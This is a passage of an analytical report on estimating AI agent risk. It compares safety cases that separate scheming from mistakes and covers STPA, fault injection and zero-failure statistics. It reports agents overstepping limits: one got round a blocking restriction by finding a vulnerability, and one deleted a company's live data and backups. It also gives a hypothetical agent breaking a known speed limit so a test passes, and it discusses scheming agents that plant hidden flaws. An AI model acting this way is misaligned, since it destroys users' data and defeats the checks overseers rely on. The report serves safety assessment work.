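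If an agent asks permission 500 times a week, and five of those requests are for something irreversible, its user sees 99 harmless requests for every one that matters. A company that adds more prompts because it fears a planning adversary can therefore make its staff less likely to catch a mistake. The prompts do harm because people still trust them after they have become useless, unlike the locked door, which blocks people's escape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people overseeing AI systems tend to trust them more than they should.

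Some of the evidence about fatigue is encouraging. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's own measurements, which indicate that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often. These users seem to change how they supervise rather than stop supervising.

One way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users mark an operation as always allowed. But a deletion command that is harmless in a test folder can be ruinous on a live system, so permission given in one place shouldn't carry over to the other. Microsoft has argued instead for sending only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. An erratic agent can be confidently wrong, so whether an action counts as high-impact needs to depend on what the command would do, not on how sure the agent is.

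Restrictions might also lead reckless agents to look for ways around them. The agent in the practitioners' study found a vulnerability only because a restriction blocked what it was trying to do. That restriction probably didn't leave anyone worse off, since without it the agent would have broadcast its messages immediately. But a company can lower the risk of such workarounds by giving the agent a legitimate way to stop and report that it can't finish whenever it adds a restriction, which worked well in Anthropic's reruns.

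## Assessments that give mistakes their own estimate

To divide a budget between attacks and accidents, a company needs an estimate of each. It can estimate deliberate and accidental harm separately and add the two, instead of treating the risk from a coherent adversary as an upper bound on the total.

### The robot maker's figures

Barrett and colleagues gave mistakes their own estimate in a trial safety case for a fictional robot maker whose AI agent writes code. The safety case limits the chance of unacceptable harm to 1 in 10,000. It allots half of that to human malice, and 1 in 40,000 each to scheming by the AI and to plain mistakes.

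These probabilities are for one company's three-month deployment, however many tasks the agent does. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Harm counts whenever it happens during the life of the robots, even if a flaw the agent writes in its first week injures people six years later.

The target is more demanding than it looks. If the agent makes 10,000 code changes in three months, a limit of 1 in 40,000 for mistakes allows an average risk of 1 in 400 million per change. Even risks within the overall limit add up across an industry. If 1,000 companies each ran such an agent all year at exactly the overall limit of 1 in 10,000 per three months, the expected total would be 0.4 unacceptable harms a year.

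The limit also applies after updates to the agent. If the company changes the agent's model, permissions or surrounding software, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product until the company has repeated its checks. This rule makes sense for an erratic agent as well as a scheming one, because a new permission can turn a harmless mistake into a serious one.

Barrett and colleagues admit that they didn't derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything. The only argument they developed in depth is the one about scheming and product code.

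### Why the shares add up

The sum is valid even if the branches aren't independent. For any three events,

P(malice or scheming or mistake) ≤ P(malice) + P(scheming) + P(mistake)

The sum counts a period twice if two kinds of harm occur in it, so it can be too high but never too low. Suppose a bad update makes the agent both careless and deceptive, so that harm from scheming and harm from mistakes always happen together, each with a chance of 1 in 40,000. The true chance of harm is then 1 in 40,000, but the sum is 1 in 20,000.

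An assessor can multiply the failure rates of the code reviewers and the robot's physical limits to get the chance that a flaw gets past both, but only if the two don't tend to fail on the same flaws.

Barrett and colleagues require each harmful scenario to go in exactly one branch. This is stricter than necessary for adding up the branches, because counting a scenario twice only makes the total too high, which errs on the side of caution. The total is too low if some scenarios fit no branch, and reckless actions may be among them.

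They define scheming as intentionally and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the company's intentions. Suppose an agent knows it isn't allowed to raise a robot's speed limit, raises it anyway so that a test will pass, and mentions the change in its report. The agent hid nothing, so this isn't scheming, but it acted intentionally, so this isn't clearly a mistake either. If the people writing each branch assume that the other branch covers this case, both will leave it out.

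The simplest fix is to define the last branch as all harm that involves neither human malice nor scheming. That branch then includes reckless actions, as well as causes nobody has thought of. Its estimate is harder to justify, but the total covers all harm.

### DeepMind's four areas

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work. It sorts the risks into four areas, according to the safeguards each one needs. In misuse, a user tells the AI to do harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, while in a mistake it doesn't know that it will cause harm. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

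Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the model or its training and which could in principle be predicted from the model, even if the model can't put it into words. A joke about death told to someone at a funeral is a mistake if nobody had told the AI about the funeral, whereas a loan system's learned bias against a minority is misalignment. Reckless actions also count as misalignment under this definition, so the two schemes can classify the same act differently.

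| What the agent does | Robot maker's safety case | DeepMind's areas |
|---|---|---|
| Plants a hidden flaw to serve its own aims | Scheming | Misalignment |
| Openly breaks a known limit to finish the task | Neither, as worded | Misalignment |
| Loses track of an earlier instruction | Mistake | Unclear |
| Deletes backups because a folder's name misled it | Mistake | Mistake |

The third row is unclear because Shah and colleagues also say that mistakes come from a lack of information or ability, and a lack of ability is a fact about the model.

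They leave mistakes out of the rest of their plan for several reasons. The first is the claim this report examines, that where people already have to defend against adversaries, those defences "should be sufficient to prevent harm from mistakes". Elsewhere, they argue, ordinary safety engineering has made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, though they concede this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. They also expect mistakes to become rarer as AI improves, which companies are working on anyway. Finally, they think there are few settings where a handful of actions could do severe harm without an adversary, and that people could keep AI out of them. The exceptions that worry them most are military uses and research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it.

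These reasons are weaker for an agent with wide permissions. DeepMind's defences against misuse mostly keep hostile people away from dangerous abilities, but an erratic agent is working for a legitimate customer. DeepMind's defences against misalignment, such as limits on access, are more useful here.

Safety engineering helps only where someone has done it. PocketOS's hosting company, for example, kept the backups in the same place as the data. Doshi, Hong and colleagues note in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight and accept the risk of accidental deletions.

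Better models won't make up for missing information either. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads a hospital's digital records but never hears what the staff tell one another. A company can also keep agents away from high stakes only if it knows what the stakes are, and PocketOS's staff didn't know when they created their credential.

The argument is much stronger for the harms it was written for. Shah and colleagues don't count harms that happen regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, as severe. When Barrett and colleagues considered reusing DeepMind's argument that its models were incapable of scheming, they took "severe" to mean a loss of over $1 billion. Their robot maker's limit was a hundredth of that.

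Shah and colleagues do recommend some safeguards against mistakes. One is to introduce AI in stages, raising the stakes as people find and fix problems, as the makers of self-driving cars have done. Another is a "shield", a separate system that checks each action before the AI can carry it out, though somebody has to decide what it should block. Engineers used a shield to keep a data centre's cooling AI within safe limits.

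### Working back from losses

Safety engineers have a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it with accidents in which every part worked as designed. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved while the engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could clear the cars.

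STPA has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that the people affected couldn't accept, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses in the worst conditions. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. Next, they look for commands that could cause a hazard. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might give those commands.

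Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to describe hazards without regard to their cause, and to avoid words such as "accidental" and "unintended". An analyst at a company like PocketOS would write that the company has no restorable copy of its live data. The hazard is the same whether the agent was hostile or confused.

*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the method, lists four ways a command can be hazardous. The examples here are for an agent that manages storage.

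| Type of hazardous command | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that safety requires | The agent moves data without copying it first |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The agent deletes the live storage volume |
| The controller gives a command too early or too late | The agent deletes the old copy before anyone has checked the new one |
| The controller stops too soon or carries on too long | The agent's clean-up continues past the test folder |

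Analysts ask only at the last step why an unsafe command might be given. Leveson and Thomas pay particular attention to false beliefs, as when a Mars lander's software treated a false sensor signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres up. The PocketOS agent's guess that its deletion would affect only the test system would be another false belief. A hostile goal could lead to the same command, and a rule that no single command may remove the last copy would prevent the deletion in either case.

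Doshi and colleagues adapted the method to AI agents, using an imaginary agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

The researchers began with the people affected and what each values. The user values privacy and colleagues value prompt notice, so a leak or a delay is a loss. The researchers derived two rules from these losses. An email must not contain details that are private to people other than its recipient, and the agent must email everyone attending after every change. Software outside the agent would check each action against the rules and ask the user only about doubtful actions.

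Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of events in a simplified model of a system, up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings. The result applies only to the model, since they hadn't yet built the software. It also depends on accurate labels, because the rules would let through an appointment wrongly marked as public. They deliberately chose an agent with one narrow job because the requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard to write down, so the method is hardest to apply to the agents that can do the most damage.

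STPA won't produce the robot maker's 1 in 40,000 figure either. Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can calculate failure probabilities only for things that fail at random, and that software and people don't fail that way. A company can use STPA to identify which mistakes to prevent, but it needs tests to find out how well it prevents them.

### Causing faults on purpose

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that engineers inject faults because many are too rare or unsafe to reproduce on a live system. A tester introduces a known error and watches what happens, since waiting for an agent to go wrong is slow and can be dangerous.

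*AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that sits between an agent and the programs it uses and alters what those programs send back. Its developers tested five set-ups, based on four models, against twelve types of fault in three groups, ten times each. The agents passed 184 of 200 runs with faults in a tool's operation and 184 of 200 with security faults, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned bad data. Failing on bad data is a common way for an honest agent to go wrong. The sample is small, and newer models may do better.

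Testers also have to consider what the agent could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome but still be different evidence. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that a folder is empty, and the agent deletes it. This shows carelessness if the agent had listed the folder after the report and seen the files, but if it never had the chance to see them, it shows that the system gave the agent no way to discover the error.

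*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a more drastic test, in which researchers made the agent itself malfunction by flipping two bits in one randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers a model learns in training. They gave the agents 218 tasks and compared clean runs with damaged ones, 6,814 in all. This damage is close to the arbitrary faults that designers of fault-tolerant computers plan for, but less like the errors of the usual erratic agent, which has intact weights and has misread the situation.

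Testers can also leave the agent out and send harmful commands straight to the safeguards. If they choose the commands at random from everything the agent's permissions allow, they will include some that a person imitating a planner would skip, such as deleting a database. This test measures the share of harmful commands that the safeguards miss. It doesn't measure how often the agent will issue such commands, so the company still needs records of the agent's real mistakes.

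### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose an agent has done *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*

This is an upper limit with 95% confidence, and it works when *n* is above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who hadn't yet had a disaster with an operation and might conclude that the operation was safe.

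The agent in the earlier example did 200,000 tasks a year. If it destroyed no databases in a trial of 1,000 tasks, that would support an upper limit of 3 destroyed databases per 1,000 tasks. At that rate, the agent could still destroy 600 databases a year.

To support a failure rate of 1 in 40,000, a company needs about 120,000 trials without a failure, or about 190,000 in total if one fails. Even a good agent could easily fall short. If its true failure rate were 1 in 80,000, half the allowed rate, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 120,000 trials without a failure.

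The robot maker is in a worse position because its limit applies to a whole deployment. It would need 120,000 clean deployments of three months each, or 30,000 years of use. Counting code changes instead doesn't help, because at 10,000 changes per deployment it would need 1.2 billion clean ones. It also couldn't call any of them clean until the robots had reached the end of their lives.

Checking the safeguards separately takes far fewer tests. Suppose reviewers catch all of 600 dangerous flaws that testers planted, and the robot's physical limits contain all of another 600. Each safeguard then has a failure rate below 1 in 200, and multiplying the two gives an upper bound of 1 in 40,000 per flaw after 1,200 tests. If the agent writes ten dangerous flaws in three months, the upper bound for the deployment is 1 in 4,000.

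*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when assessors combine such limits, so multiplying them is more cautious than it looks. In this example, the 1,200 clean tests support a limit of about 1 in 160,000 per flaw. If the true figure were any higher, the two failure rates would add up to more than 1 in 200, so the chance of no failures in 600 tests of each would be under 5%.

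But both calculations assume that the safeguards don't fail on the same flaws, and that the planted flaws resemble the agent's own. Barrett and colleagues plan to plant flaws written by a capable adversary. A company that wants an estimate for mistakes should also plant copies of mistakes its agent has made.

### The cost of a second branch

Two estimates take more work than one, and it is reasonable to worry that a company that has to fill in two branches may do one properly and leave the other vague. Barrett and colleagues postponed the argument about mistakes, and Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside altogether.

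Much of the work serves both branches, however. Evidence about the robot's physical limits supports each of them, and a company that already plants hostile flaws to test its reviewers can add ordinary ones with little extra effort. A separate branch also makes neglect of mistakes easier to see. Any reader of the robot maker's case can see that the mistake branch has no argument under it, whereas an assessment of the planner alone would not show that anything was missing.

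A company can make the blank harder to ignore by entering only what its evidence supports. Suppose the robot maker has shown that the risk from scheming is below 1 in 40,000. Its only evidence about mistakes is that the agent writes one dangerous flaw every three months and that reviewers caught all 300 flaws that testers planted. That evidence supports an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the risk from mistakes. The limit on the total risk is then also about 1 in 100, and more work on scheming would hardly change it.

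That 1 in 100 is an upper limit, and the true risk may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends using everything known about the risk to estimate a range of likely values. A manager who compares an upper limit for mistakes with a best guess for scheming will overspend on mistakes because nobody has tested for them much. The company should report both an upper limit and a best guess for each risk.

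The split doesn't have to be equal. The robot maker could allow 3 in 80,000 for mistakes and 1 in 80,000 for scheming, which still totals 1 in 20,000. Testing mistakes directly would then take 80,000 clean trials instead of 120,000, but the robot maker would need a stronger argument about scheming.

AI developers are in the best position to gather the evidence, because they can collect data on mistakes from many customers. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers describe how their models fail and supply reliability figures, as component makers do in other safety-critical industries. The robot maker in their paper had to build its own case because developers don't currently give customers one they can use.
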